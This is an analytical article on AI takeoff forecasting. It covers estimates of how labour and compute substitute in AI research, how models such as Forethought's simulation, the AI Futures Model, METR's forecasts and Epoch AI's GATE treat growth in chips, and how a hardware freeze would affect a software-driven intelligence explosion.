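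The elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is the percentage change in compute per employee that goes with a 1% change in the ratio of wages to compute prices. It is estimated from how companies respond to prices. Compute has become far cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the two are good substitutes, companies should have bought so much more compute per researcher that compute's share of their spending rose, whereas if they are poor substitutes, companies should have kept closer to their old mix.

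The data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, a total of 27 company-years. Using raw compute, Whitfill and Wu estimate an elasticity of substitution between labour and compute of 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. They then count near-frontier experiments instead, dividing research compute by training compute. The price of such an experiment has risen faster than wages because training runs have grown so much, yet companies have kept paying for them. On this measure the elasticity is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. An elasticity of 0 would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

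| Data or method | Raw compute | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 company-years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Local wages used to isolate the effect of prices | 2.77 | 0.13 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar, but the raw-compute estimate in the last row is below 1. That estimate appears to come from an exchange with the same commenter. If better software lets each chip run more experiments, the effective price of compute has fallen faster than hardware prices have. Adjusting for this, with software efficiency doubling every eight months, lowered the estimate to 0.89. The standard error is 0.10, so the true value could easily be 1. An estimate of 0.89 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.12, which is inside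 Davidson's range. But it measures experiments at fixed capability, where a negative ρ doesn't create a ceiling.

The weakest part of the data is research compute, which Whitfill and Wu could not observe. They relied on a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, and they warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong because of it. The quantity they are explaining is also calculated from training compute, which the second regression uses as a control. Because of this overlap, it is to be expected that the regression fits closely, accounting for 98% of the variation.

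Even the ratio for 2024 is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate of OpenAI's research and development compute, with 90% going to experiments and 10% to final training runs, that implies a ratio 27 times higher. The two sources may differ in what they count as research and what they count as training. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the estimated elasticity, but a change in the ratio over the decade would.

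Other inputs are also rough. The headcounts include sales and operations staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. A commenter calculated that the method implied research compute worth about $30 million for OpenAI in 2024, but the company spent at least $1 billion. Another doubted that AI companies balance their spending as the method requires, and guessed that Anthropic would gain more from extra researchers than from extra chips, even though it spends more on chips. Fast-growing companies can't always hire the people they want, and large buyers may get discounts on chips.

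The study also treats all researchers as equal. Companies could not hire researchers who thought 30 times faster, so their past choices provide no evidence of how well such researchers would use scarce compute.

Whitfill and Wu at first leaned towards the near-frontier version. They argued that if raw compute were the right measure, adding the size of training runs to the regression should not have changed the answer, but it changed a great deal. They conceded that this argument is far from conclusive, since both versions may be wrong, and the paper takes no side. An elasticity of 0 is also hard to accept literally, because it would mean that the best imaginable workforce could not speed up research at all. In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), Whitfill and Tom Cunningham say the evidence for a bottleneck, from experiments or anything else, is not overwhelming.

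### Research with a tenth of the compute

Asking researchers directly avoids having to reconstruct company accounts. Kokotajlo and Lifland report an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, who estimated how much slower their work would go with a tenth of their compute. The median answer was 40% slower, and answers ranged from no change to 80% slower. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought researchers at leading companies depended more on compute, so they assumed a 60% slowdown for them. Extending this to a thirtieth of the compute, they estimated research would run at 22% of normal speed.

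They use that figure to estimate how much faster research would go if people thought 30 times faster but their hardware stayed the same. These researchers would have a thirtieth of the usual compute for each hour of thinking. If that reduced their productivity per hour of thinking to 22% of normal, research would go about 7 times faster overall.

The poll is more informative about the weight of compute than about ρ. If compute had half the weight, cutting it to a tenth would leave research at 32% of its normal speed with ρ at 0, 28% at −0.2 and 24% at −0.4. People guessing about their own work can't make distinctions that fine. But the same values of ρ lead to very different ceilings once labour has grown a hundred-thousandfold. The median answer, 60% of normal speed, suggests a smaller weight for compute, roughly 0.2.

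The same six people also estimated how much faster they would work with ten times the compute, and the median was only 1.18 times. Their answers suggest that extra compute would help much less than losing compute would hurt, which is consistent with labour and compute being poor substitutes. The CES formula fits both medians with a ρ of about −0.57 and a weight for compute of about 12%. This ρ is lower than the factory data suggest, but compute has so little weight that the ceiling is about 40, well above the 6 that Davidson derived from the factory estimate. Six informal answers can't support numbers this precise, and safety researchers may need less compute than the people who train frontier systems.

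## How models set the path of compute when it may grow

New chips raise the limit on research speed only as fast as they arrive. A modeler who lets compute grow must decide what makes it grow, how a developer divides it and what eventually stops its growth. The simplest choice is to set the path of compute in advance. More complete models make that path depend on investors' decisions, or on AI systems that design and build chips.

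### A path written down in advance

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that the leading AI company's compute will grow 3.4-fold a year until December 2027, because the world's AI compute grows 2.25-fold a year and the company's share of it grows 1.5-fold. The rising share accounts for about a third of the growth on a log scale, but it can't rise forever. At that rate, a company that began with a tenth of the world's AI compute would have all of it in less than six years, and after that its compute could grow only as fast as the world total.

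The forecast also divides the compute, with about 35% going to experiments, 20% to generating training data, and only 5–10% to running the AI researchers. Under the law of motion, this split would be best only if labour's weight were between about 0.13 and 0.22, below even the sceptics' estimate of one third.

Forethought uses a path set in advance in the "gradual boost" variant of its simulation. This variant starts before full automation, when AI adds only 10% to the pace of progress. The speed-up then rises linearly for five years until it reaches the main version's range of 2 to 32. Forethought attributes the rise to growing compute, which doubles 12 times in those five years and then stops growing. During that period, compute grows 5.3-fold a year, faster than the 4.2-fold that Davidson and colleagues give for recent years.

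| Amount of progress | Frozen compute | Gradual boost |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years in one year | 56% | 59% |
| At least 10 years in one year | 17% | 32% |
| At least 3 years in four months | 41% | 48% |
| At least 10 years in four months | 12% | 24% |

(The frozen figures differ by a point from those quoted earlier because they come from a separate set of random draws.)

Forethought changed two other inputs when it let compute grow, so the rise from 17% to 32% cannot be attributed to growing compute alone. It raised the median of r from 1.2 to 1.7 and moved the limits of software from 11 to 14 years of progress away. Both changes make sense for a run that starts earlier, before researchers have used up the easier improvements. Forethought suggests that the two changes explain the more dramatic results.

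Recalculating from Forethought's published rule, with every other input at its median, separates the effects. The measure is the number of software doublings in the fastest year of each run.

| Run | r at the start | Limits, in years of progress | Doublings in the fastest year | Equivalent years of past progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen compute | 1.2 | 11 | 35 | 4.4 |
| Gradual boost, inputs unchanged | 1.2 | 11 | 17 | 2.1 |
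| Gradual boost, as Forethought ran it | 1.7 | 14 | 62 | 7.8 |

With r and the limits unchanged, the gradual boost leads to less progress in the fastest year than in the frozen run, because software uses up some of its room for improvement while the speed-up is still small. So in the median case, the increase comes entirely from the higher r and the more distant limits, and the gradual boost offsets part of their effect.

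Compute enters the variant's equations only through the speed-up, which depends only on elapsed time, so every result would be the same if compute doubled six times in the five years instead of 12. In the last run in the table, most of the burst is over before the end of the second year, when compute has doubled fewer than five times. The burst comes this early because the rule treats research labour as proportional to software from the first day, even though AI adds only 10% to the pace at that point.

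The new value of r, 1.7, is also hard to reconcile with growing compute because it still includes both of Forethought's deductions for frozen hardware. The deduction for experiment compute would be right if the rule had a separate term for the extra experiments, but it has none. The deduction for the scale of hardware should apply in full only once compute stops growing. Keeping both deductions probably understates the effect of growing compute, while the rule's early feedback makes software take off too soon. Nobody has worked out which error is larger.

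### A path that slows down

A model can have compute growth slow gradually, rather than hold steady until it stops on a particular day. In the *AI Futures Model* (2025), growth slows as developers run up against limits on chip production, investment and energy. The model comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. It forecasts when AI will do all the coding at a leading company, then when it will match the best human researcher in "research taste" (skill at choosing experiments and learning from them), and finally when it will become superintelligent, meaning much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

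In the group's earlier model, compute and staff grew faster. Slowing that growth delayed the median date for a superhuman coder by about a year. Labour was also the only input to software research in the earlier model, and adding experiment compute as an input delayed the date by about another year.

The model bases the split of compute on assumptions about how companies behave instead of calculating the best split, partly because "best" is hard to define. A developer that only wanted the strongest possible system on 31 December would use all its compute for experiments for most of the year and then switch everything to training, but no real company works to a single deadline like that. The milestones also fix some shares. An AI counts as an automated coder only if it can replace the company's coders using 5% of the compute, and as a superhuman researcher only if it can match the best human's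 research taste using 1%.

The group tests for a feedback loop by asking what would happen after full automation if research taste improved but compute and coding did not. In the median case, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed would take 20% longer than the last, which is a fizzle. In 38% of simulations, the doublings would get shorter. But compute keeps growing in the full model, so a fizzle usually delays superintelligence until the company has more compute.

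The older *AI 2027* takeoff model assumed no growth in compute, and at the median, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last. The new model gives a lower probability to both very fast and very slow takeoffs, which the AI Futures Project attributes to compute now growing. One would expect this from the equations for steady growth, since extra compute matters most when the software loop is weak. But the group also became less optimistic about how quickly research taste improves, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of compute growth. It did not report a run with compute frozen at full automation and everything else unchanged.

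The model has 33 parameters, many of them guesses. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reduces these to eight and assumes that compute and algorithms keep improving at current rates. Its median forecast is that AI will do more than 99% of AI research and development by late 2032. In most simulations, AI becomes 1,000 to 10 million times more efficient by 2035, and research output rises 300- to 3,000-fold. METR gets these results without fully automated coding or superhuman research taste. They show what steady growth could do without more dramatic feedback, but they depend on compute growth continuing at its current rate for nearly a decade.

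### What a slowdown would cost

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much a slowdown in compute would delay AI progress. It measures progress by METR's time horizon, the length of software task that AI can complete with a given reliability, where length is the time the task takes a person.

Their model has two steps. The time horizon depends on effective compute, and the algorithms improve through experiments, under a law of motion like the one used so far but with experiment compute as the only research input. If experiment compute grows steadily, the growth rate of algorithms soon settles at λ/β times the growth rate of experiment compute. If training and experiment compute also grow in step,

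growth of time horizon = e × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

where e is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues estimate e at about 0.45 by comparing small and large versions of the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models. With λ/β at about 0.95, the horizon should grow nearly 0.9 times as fast as compute. That fits OpenAI's record from 2018 to 2025, when the two grew at almost the same rate. In this model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

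They then use OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending, which follows the historical trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. AI that can complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years late. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. For example, if growth halved in 2028, a milestone due in 2030 would arrive two years late, and one due in 2034 would arrive six years late.

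The delays could be longer if each extra unit of compute lengthens the horizon by less as AI improves. There is weak evidence for this, from only two families of models. When the forecast accounts for it, even a one-week horizon is delayed by seven years instead of two. The dates are probably too late, though, because the forecast extends a trend in which horizons doubled every seven months, and the AI Futures Project puts the recent doubling time at about four months.

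The model's larger limitation is that it rules out a software explosion by leaving out AI labour. If compute froze, algorithms would improve more and more slowly, however many AI researchers the developer could run. Whitfill and colleagues say that their forecast holds only until such an explosion begins. Adding human staff to the model changes little. With staff growing 1.6-fold a year, as they have at OpenAI, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Replacing those staff with AI researchers would restore the full law of motion, in which the outcome depends on r.

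Several forecasts predict that compute growth will slow. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that larger projects take longer to complete, and that investors unsure of their returns will expand in steps, waiting to see what one generation of AI earns before they pay for the next. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, argues that funding can't sustain the present pace beyond about 2029 and that repeating this decade's growth in training compute would then take until about 2050. A mild slowdown could come sooner. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI's forecast of its own data-centre capacity could mean growth of 2.5-fold a year to 2027, down from 3-fold.

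In the more pessimistic forecast, funding runs short if AI has not delivered a transformative commercial success by then. AI that could do all the work of AI researchers would probably be such a success, or at least persuade investors that one was close. A model that slows compute growth on a fixed date, whatever AI can do, may therefore impose the slowdown in the runs where investors would be most eager to spend.

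### Letting investors decide

A model can instead make spending depend on what AI can do. Tom Davidson took this approach in a 2023 report, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. Epoch AI coded his model and published *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, which lets readers change the inputs.

Davidson starts from an estimate of the effective compute needed to train AI that could do every task, based on comparisons with the human brain. Davidson also estimates how much less would be enough to automate 20% of tasks. As effective compute rises from the lower figure to the higher one, AI takes over more of the work of improving both software and chips. The speed of research depends on the share of tasks AI can do and the compute available for running AI and for experiments. Better chips and higher spending increase training compute, better software multiplies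 it, and the resulting AI automates more tasks.

So a frozen-hardware model leaves out several links in Davidson's loop, including the ones he later omitted when he co-wrote Forethought's simulation. Forethought presents that omission as a trade-off in which Davidson's 2023 model covers hardware research, spending and partial automation, while the simulation treats software progress after full automation more carefully.

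Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, puts the same kind of loop inside a model of the whole economy. It is "endogenous" because it calculates investment, which a simpler model would take as given. AI that can do more tasks raises economic output, which makes further compute more profitable, so investment goes up. Suppose a data centre costs $100 billion and will earn $300 billion if AI can automate some large industry, and nothing if it can't. The data centre is worth building once the chance of automation passes one in three. Spending can therefore jump before the automation happens, and a developer could reach full automation with far more compute than a simple trend would suggest.

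Adjustment costs keep investment from jumping all at once. Expanding quickly costs more per unit than expanding slowly, just as a company pays extra to get a factory built in half the time. A boom in the model therefore takes several years. Epoch AI also offers optional additions, one of which accounts for investors' uncertainty about how AI will turn out.

Fixed compute is an ordinary assumption about one input in Forethought's simulation, but in *GATE* it would mean that investors refused to buy chips just as chips became more valuable than ever. That makes sense only if something outside the model, such as a law or a broken supply chain, stopped them. Comparing high and low adjustment costs is more natural in *GATE*, though this changes only how fast compute responds and doesn't hold it fixed.

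With its original settings, Davidson's 2023 model predicted that AI would first be able to do every task in 2040. The AI Futures Project reports that newer data move this date to the late 2020s or early 2030s, because compute and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson expected. *GATE*'s median settings give 2034. According to the AI Futures Project, both models also simulate what happens after AI research is fully automated, but their creators don't claim that the models do this well. The models are therefore more useful for estimating how much compute a developer will have when a takeoff starts than for comparing takeoffs with and without new chips.

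### When AI designs and builds the chips

Investors can speed up the growth of compute for a while by spending a larger share of their income on it. That share can't exceed 100%, so eventually compute grows only as fast as incomes rise and chips get cheaper. For the growth rate of compute to keep rising, AI has to improve the chips or the means of making them. Davidson and colleagues describe a feedback loop for each. In the chip-technology loop, AI does the research now done at companies such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML, and the better chips run more and better AI researchers. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots do all the work of producing chips, from mining the raw materials to building and running the factories.

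The condition for acceleration is the same as for software. If software stood still and AI did all the chip research, doubling the compute would double the number of AI chip researchers, and compute growth would speed up if they could produce more than one further doubling. Historically, each doubling of total hardware research effort, including laboratories and equipment as well as people, has come with about five doublings of computation per dollar. Under the formula used earlier for software, growth would accelerate with a fixed stock of equipment if labour had more than a fifth of the weight in research effort, although the returns should fall as chips approach physical limits.

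The case is simpler for production. If robots can build everything needed to make more robots and factories, twice as many robots build twice as much. If the robots also improve, doubling their number more than doubles output, unless raw materials become scarce faster than innovation can make up for it.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates on its own | Chance when combined with the loops above it | Room for improvement, in orders of magnitude |
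|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new system | 50% | 50% | 12 |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make the chips | 65% | 75% | 6 |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | 90% | 5 |

Davidson and colleagues call these numbers very rough, and the estimates leave out human obstacles such as regulation. The increase from 50% to 90% is still the clearest published estimate of how much growing compute could raise the odds of acceleration. It is much larger than any effect of steady growth in the law of motion, where a constant growth rate leaves the long-run condition almost unchanged. But the 90% is the chance that progress will accelerate *eventually*.

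Delays keep these loops out of the early part of a takeoff. Factories can start making a new chip design within weeks, but replacing the existing stock takes far longer. NVIDIA's revenue from AI chips has doubled about every 12 months, which suggests factories need about a year to make as many chips as already exist. Suppose AI designed a chip twice as good on the first day and every factory switched to it at once. After a year, the world would have three times its original compute instead of twice. At Forethought's central values, that extra 50% would make software research at most 28% faster by the end of the year, even if some of the chips ran AI researchers. By comparison, full automation speeds up software research eightfold at the start of the median run.

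A single developer could do better by taking a larger share of the new chips. Davidson and his co-authors also expect the delays to shrink as AI finds faster ways to adapt and build factories, so a large software explosion could lead straight into a fast hardware explosion. They consider two slower scenarios plausible too. In one, software improves about a thousandfold and then stalls until new chips arrive. In the other, software never accelerates by itself, and all three loops together start at about the pace of 2020–2024 and speed up over time.

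The AI Futures Model leaves out all chip research and production by AI, but one of its developers, Eli Lifland, has adjusted its results by hand to account for them. With his parameters, the model gives a 26% chance that AI will go from fully automated coding to superintelligence in under a year, and a 43% chance that this will take under three years. He raises these to 30% and 60%, mainly because AI could automate hardware work and because AI researchers could move to projects that need less compute. His increase is larger for three years than for one, which is the pattern that hardware delays would produce.

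In the table's last column, only the gradual-boost and chip-loop rows compare progress on fixed compute with progress on growing compute, and the gradual-boost comparison also changes other inputs.

| Model | What makes compute grow | How it is divided | What slows or stops it | Effect of less compute growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, gradual boost | A set path: 12 doublings in five years | No division; it acts only through the speed-up | A cap after five years | Ten years of progress in one: 17% frozen, 32% growing |
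| AI Futures Project | A set path that flattens | Assumptions about company behaviour | Limits on chips, money and energy | No frozen run reported; fizzles wait for more compute |
| Whitfill and colleagues | OpenAI's spending projection | Training and experiments grow in step | Slower spending after about 2028 | One-month horizon in 2033 instead of 2029 |
| Davidson's 2023 model | Spending and automated chip research | Training, experiments and running AI | Available money and returns to chip research | Not intended for progress after full automation |
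| *GATE* | Investment that responds to returns | Training, experiments and running AI | Adjustment costs and, optionally, investor uncertainty | Not intended for progress after full automation |
| Davidson and colleagues, chip loops | AI that designs and builds chips | Training and running more copies of AI | Factory delays, then physical limits | Chance of acceleration: 50% with software alone, 90% with all three loops |

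## Which scenario fits the next few years

AI companies will almost certainly keep getting new chips after they automate their research, so compute is unlikely to stay constant. A model that holds hardware fixed can still be a good approximation if software improves so quickly that the takeoff ends before many new chips arrive. The choice of scenario therefore depends first on how long the takeoff lasts.

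Suppose better software raises effective compute 1,000-fold after full automation, a gain Forethought equates with three years of AI progress at recent rates. The table shows how much physical compute would grow over the same period. The percentages are physical compute's share of the combined gain, on a log scale.

| Time software takes to gain 1,000-fold | Compute grows 2.5-fold a year | Compute grows 5-fold a year |
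|---|---|---|
| One year | 2.5-fold (12%) | 5-fold (19%) |
| Three years | 16-fold (28%) | 125-fold (41%) |
| Five years | 98-fold (40%) | 3,125-fold (54%) |

In a one-year explosion, software contributes 3 orders of magnitude and new chips add less than 1. If the same software gain takes five years, new chips add 2 to 3.5 orders of magnitude and may matter as much as software.

These figures exclude the extra experiments that new chips make possible. In the earlier calculations for steady compute growth, those experiments had a modest effect in the first year.

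The table counts time from the start of full automation. Compute that developers add before then is part of both scenarios, because a frozen-hardware model starts with whatever chips exist on that day. Supply figures for 2026 and 2027 are therefore directly relevant to choosing between the scenarios only if full automation comes soon. If it comes in the 2030s, the choice depends on how fast compute is growing then.

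### Chips already on the way

Leading developers have recently added compute at close to the table's higher rate, while the world's total has grown at closer to the lower one. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025. The compute used in the largest training runs had been growing four- to fivefold a year, although data on the leading companies' models are limited after early 2025.

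OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has published its data-centre capacity over several years. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) uses those figures to estimate that OpenAI's computing capacity grew 17-fold in two years, from the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 to 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025.

A single site can grow even faster, because a company can put most of its new chips in one place. At the end of 2025, xAI's two Memphis data centres had the equivalent of about 550,000 H100s, roughly 300,000 of them in the older one, Colossus 1. xAI now aims to expand the newer one, Colossus 2, to about 1.4 million, more than five times its capacity at the end of 2025. Growth at a single site matters most for the size of the largest training run.

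Spending plans suggest that compute will keep growing. The biggest cloud companies spent $156.1 billion on capital investments in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch AI had forecast $155.1 billion by extending the existing trend, and the same trend gives $770 billion for 2026 and more than $1 trillion for 2027. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, plans to spend up to $56 billion in 2026 on expanding its capacity, and Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that its customers are still asking for more.

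Some of this compute will arrive regardless of what AI can do by then. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, but Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million were running, depending on how long installation takes. Even if chip production had stopped at the start of 2026, installing the chips already sold would have increased the compute in operation by 25% to 67%.

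Contracts cover compute that will arrive further in the future. In April 2026 Anthropic signed deals with Amazon and Google for several gigawatts of extra capacity, which will come online over a number of years. OpenAI's president testified that the company expects to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times the 2025 figure. Buyers can renegotiate or default, so these orders are less certain than chips already in a warehouse. But a developer that automated its research tomorrow would probably still receive most of the chips it was due over the following year.

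Compute would also keep growing if spending on chips stopped rising, so even a long stagnation in the chip market would be very different from fixed hardware. The world's stock of compute tripled in 2025, which means about two-thirds of it was new that year. Suppose buyers kept spending the same amount every year, chips became 30% more cost-effective each year (their historical rate, according to Epoch AI) and nobody retired old ones. The stock would then grow 1.9-fold in one year, 4.5-fold in three and almost ninefold in five.

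### How far supply can respond

Full automation would give developers a strong reason to want more chips than they had ordered. Installing finished hardware takes weeks to a few months, making as many chips as already exist takes about a year, and building new chip factories takes several years.

*Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*, a forum post on recursive self-improvement (RSI), argues that the need for factories will slow compute growth just when a takeoff might be under way. Limits on skilled labour and on the supply of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest features on advanced chips, would hold growth below its recent exponential pace from about 2028. Growth would slow more sharply from about 2032, when companies would be retiring old chips almost as fast as they installed new ones.

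Commenters objected that TSMC is unlikely to repeat its recent mistake of building too few factories, that chip designs will keep improving, and that Google and Chinese companies could fill gaps left by Nvidia. The author replied that transistors no longer shrink much and that newer manufacturing processes need more time on EUV machines for each wafer. Better designs would then add less computing power than they used to, and every chip company would compete for the same machines. The post gives no count of EUV machines, so its dates are imprecise. But the delays it relies on are real and make a sudden surge in world chip production unlikely within a year of full automation.

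A leading developer can expand its compute faster than world production by taking chips from other users. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents were about 11% of the 16 million that may have been running at the end of 2025. If it could outbid everyone else, it could increase its compute roughly ninefold with no new chips.

This room for growth is limited. Epoch AI considers a case where OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five.

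Continuing to quadruple the two companies' compute after that would require the industry to more than double its investment every year, starting from around $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. The 3,125-fold figure in the table therefore assumes that this acceleration has already begun. For a five-year period without it, the 2.5-fold column is more plausible, though even that rate may be hard to sustain.

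The money for a faster expansion of compute is growing quickly. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, and was reportedly approaching $45 billion by May. Together, the latest figures come to about a ninth of the $770 billion that hyperscalers are on course to invest in 2026.

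Most of that investment must therefore depend on profits from other businesses and on what investors expect AI to earn. This makes it harder to separate growth in compute that would happen anyway from growth that depends on AI progress, because companies placed many of today's orders in the hope that AI would improve. An unusually good or bad year for AI would change orders for later years much more than deliveries already due. A modeler can reasonably treat the path of compute as given over a year or two, but over five years it depends on what AI achieves, as in *GATE* and Davidson's 2023 model.

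### How much reaches research

Takeoff models depend on research compute, which can grow faster or slower than total compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and development and serving customers in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024. Its research compute therefore grew more slowly than its total compute. If research had received two-thirds of the compute in 2024, research compute would have grown about threefold while the total grew fourfold.

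Customers may take a still larger share of developers' compute. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them. The hourly price of renting an AI chip has also risen by about 30% in 2026, which suggests that supply is tight. If a developer's total compute grew 2.5-fold in a year while the share used for research fell from a half to a fifth, its research compute would stay constant, as Forethought assumes.

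Full automation would probably have the opposite effect. Once a chip running AI researchers was worth more to the developer than a chip serving customers, the developer would want to move compute into research. Starting from an even split, it could at most double its research compute, which is as much as five to nine months of new chips would add at the growth rates in the table. But it could do this immediately and without a supplier. Early in a takeoff, how the developer allocates its existing chips could therefore matter more than deliveries of new ones.

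A developer that moved its compute from serving customers to research would lose revenue that helps pay for its next chips. It might accept the loss if it expected the takeoff to end within months. Over several years it would need either customers or very patient investors, so in a long takeoff a large part of the new compute would probably not go to research.

### What each forecast takes for granted

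None of the main positions depends on the supply of new chips stopping. Forethought expects compute to keep growing and holds it constant as a conservative simplification. This makes little difference as long as most of the progress in a software explosion happens within about a year. If r turned out to be well below 1, progress would be spread over many years, and leaving out new chips would be a serious omission.

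Davidson and colleagues add that software would come first because a developer trying to speed up AI progress would start with the improvements that produce results soonest, especially changes made after a model's initial training. It would turn to better chip designs as the quick software gains ran out, and then to new factories. On this view, the early takeoff resembles the frozen-hardware scenario, and growing compute matters more at each later stage.

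Ege Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, expects the shortage of compute to take effect much sooner. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), he gives about a 10% chance that algorithmic progress will become ten times faster for at least a few months in the next decade while the stock of compute no more than doubles. A stock that triples every year doubles in seven to eight months, so a shorter burst could meet this condition even with chips arriving at their recent pace. If algorithms normally improve threefold a year, three months at ten times that pace would improve them about 16-fold.

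Like other sceptics, Erdil points to scarce experiments and to algorithms that help only at large scale. He adds that AI research involves a lot of messy practical work, so automating it may be about as hard as automating remote work in general. He concedes that these arguments "are not very strong", and says that if they are wrong, a software-only singularity is about as likely as not.

In their Epoch AI article on broad automation, Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that once experiments became the bottleneck, progress would have to wait for people and machines to make more chips. AI could speed this up, but only if companies were using it throughout the chip supply chain and probably in much of the wider economy. Software and compute would then accelerate together, after AI had changed ordinary work. Erdil's median estimate was that remote work would be fully automated in about 20 years,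 partly because he expected the AI industry's revenue growth to slow. Revenue growth had not slowed by the summer of 2026. Fortune reported in August that Nvidia's quarterly revenue had doubled in a year to $96 billion.

In January 2026, people discussed online how to tell in advance whether a software-only takeoff was coming. The person who started the discussion proposed looking for shrinking doubling times in leading companies' algorithmic progress, but accepted that growing experiment compute could produce the same pattern. They expected fairly decisive evidence by 2030.

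One reply argued that research by humans, or by AI systems that resemble them, might reveal little. A software-only takeoff might need AI to scale up some mental ability that humanity can barely increase, such as drawing good conclusions from very few experiments, or developing theories in a few years that would take people a thousand. Without such an ability, the software loop would be slow enough for AI companies to earn tens of trillions of dollars and buy 100 times more compute before superintelligence arrived.

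A hundredfold increase takes five years at 2.5-fold a year and almost three at fivefold. The revenue condition is harder to meet. Erdil estimates that people around the world earn about $20 trillion a year for work they could do remotely. AI companies could take in tens of trillions only by replacing a large part of that work or by accumulating revenue over many years. The reply therefore reaches much the same conclusion as Erdil's argument, that if software progress is slow, broad automation comes first and pays for the chips.

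The same commenter said the idea is hard to test, because a more capable generation of AI might start a software-only takeoff even if an earlier one failed to. By the time people had seen enough failures to give up on the idea, so much new compute would have arrived that nobody could clearly call a later takeoff software-only. The post's author replied that the first AIs to do research will probably work much like a large human workforce, and that if the returns to that kind of labour are too low, the compounding may never start.

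The AI Futures Project takes a middle position, in which compute keeps growing after full automation but more and more slowly, as chips, money and energy run short. Its median case is a fizzle, so the wait for new chips matters. If the EUV argument is right, that wait would be longest for a developer that automated its research around 2030, when the easy growth in chip supply would be over and robot-built factories would still be years away.

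Data could run short as well as hardware, which is why one reader of Epoch AI's newsletter doubts that a software-only singularity will happen. The reader expects that by the time AI automates research, companies will have spent tens of billions of dollars on specially built training tasks for every kind of office work. The easy gains from better data would then be gone whether compute is fixed or growing, which is a reason to lower r in both scenarios.

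### A freeze by decision

Governments or companies could also deliberately stop compute from growing. The models could then help predict the effects of that policy. But a rule that froze one kind of compute could leave other kinds free to grow.

A treaty that halted chip production would eventually fix the world's stock, once companies had installed the chips already sold. Any one developer could still increase its compute by buying or renting chips from others. A limit on each developer's total compute would come closer to the scenario in the models, although the developer could still move chips from serving customers to research. A cap on the size of training runs would still allow compute for experiments to grow. Eth and Davidson warn that rapid software progress would also make such thresholds outdated, because developers could build increasingly capable systems without exceeding them.

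Even a complete hardware freeze might allow a great deal of progress. The table extends Eth and Davidson's example of a fizzle by two doublings. In their example, the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7.

| Doubling | Length in days | Days since full automation | Software level relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 30 | 2 |
| Second | 41 | 71 | 4 |
| Third | 55 | 126 | 8 |
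| Fourth | 74 | 200 | 16 |
| Fifth | 100 | 300 | 32 |
| Sixth | 134 | 434 | 64 |
| Seventh | 181 | 615 | 128 |

Eth and Davidson very roughly equate the first year's gain, about 30-fold, with the yearly improvement in the best AI systems today, which comes from better software, better chips and higher spending combined. If a government stopped all hardware growth once AI could do all AI research, AI might therefore still improve from that level at about the current pace for another year. Eth and Davidson say anyone planning a pause around that time should allow for this.

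The freeze would have more effect the longer it lasted. Without it, compute might have grown 2.5- to 5-fold in the first year, so on a log scale the freeze would directly remove between a fifth and a third of the combined gain from compute and software. In the second year software would improve only about fourfold, so losing the same growth in compute would remove roughly half of that year's combined gain. The actual loss would be somewhat larger in both years, because new chips would also have sped up software research.

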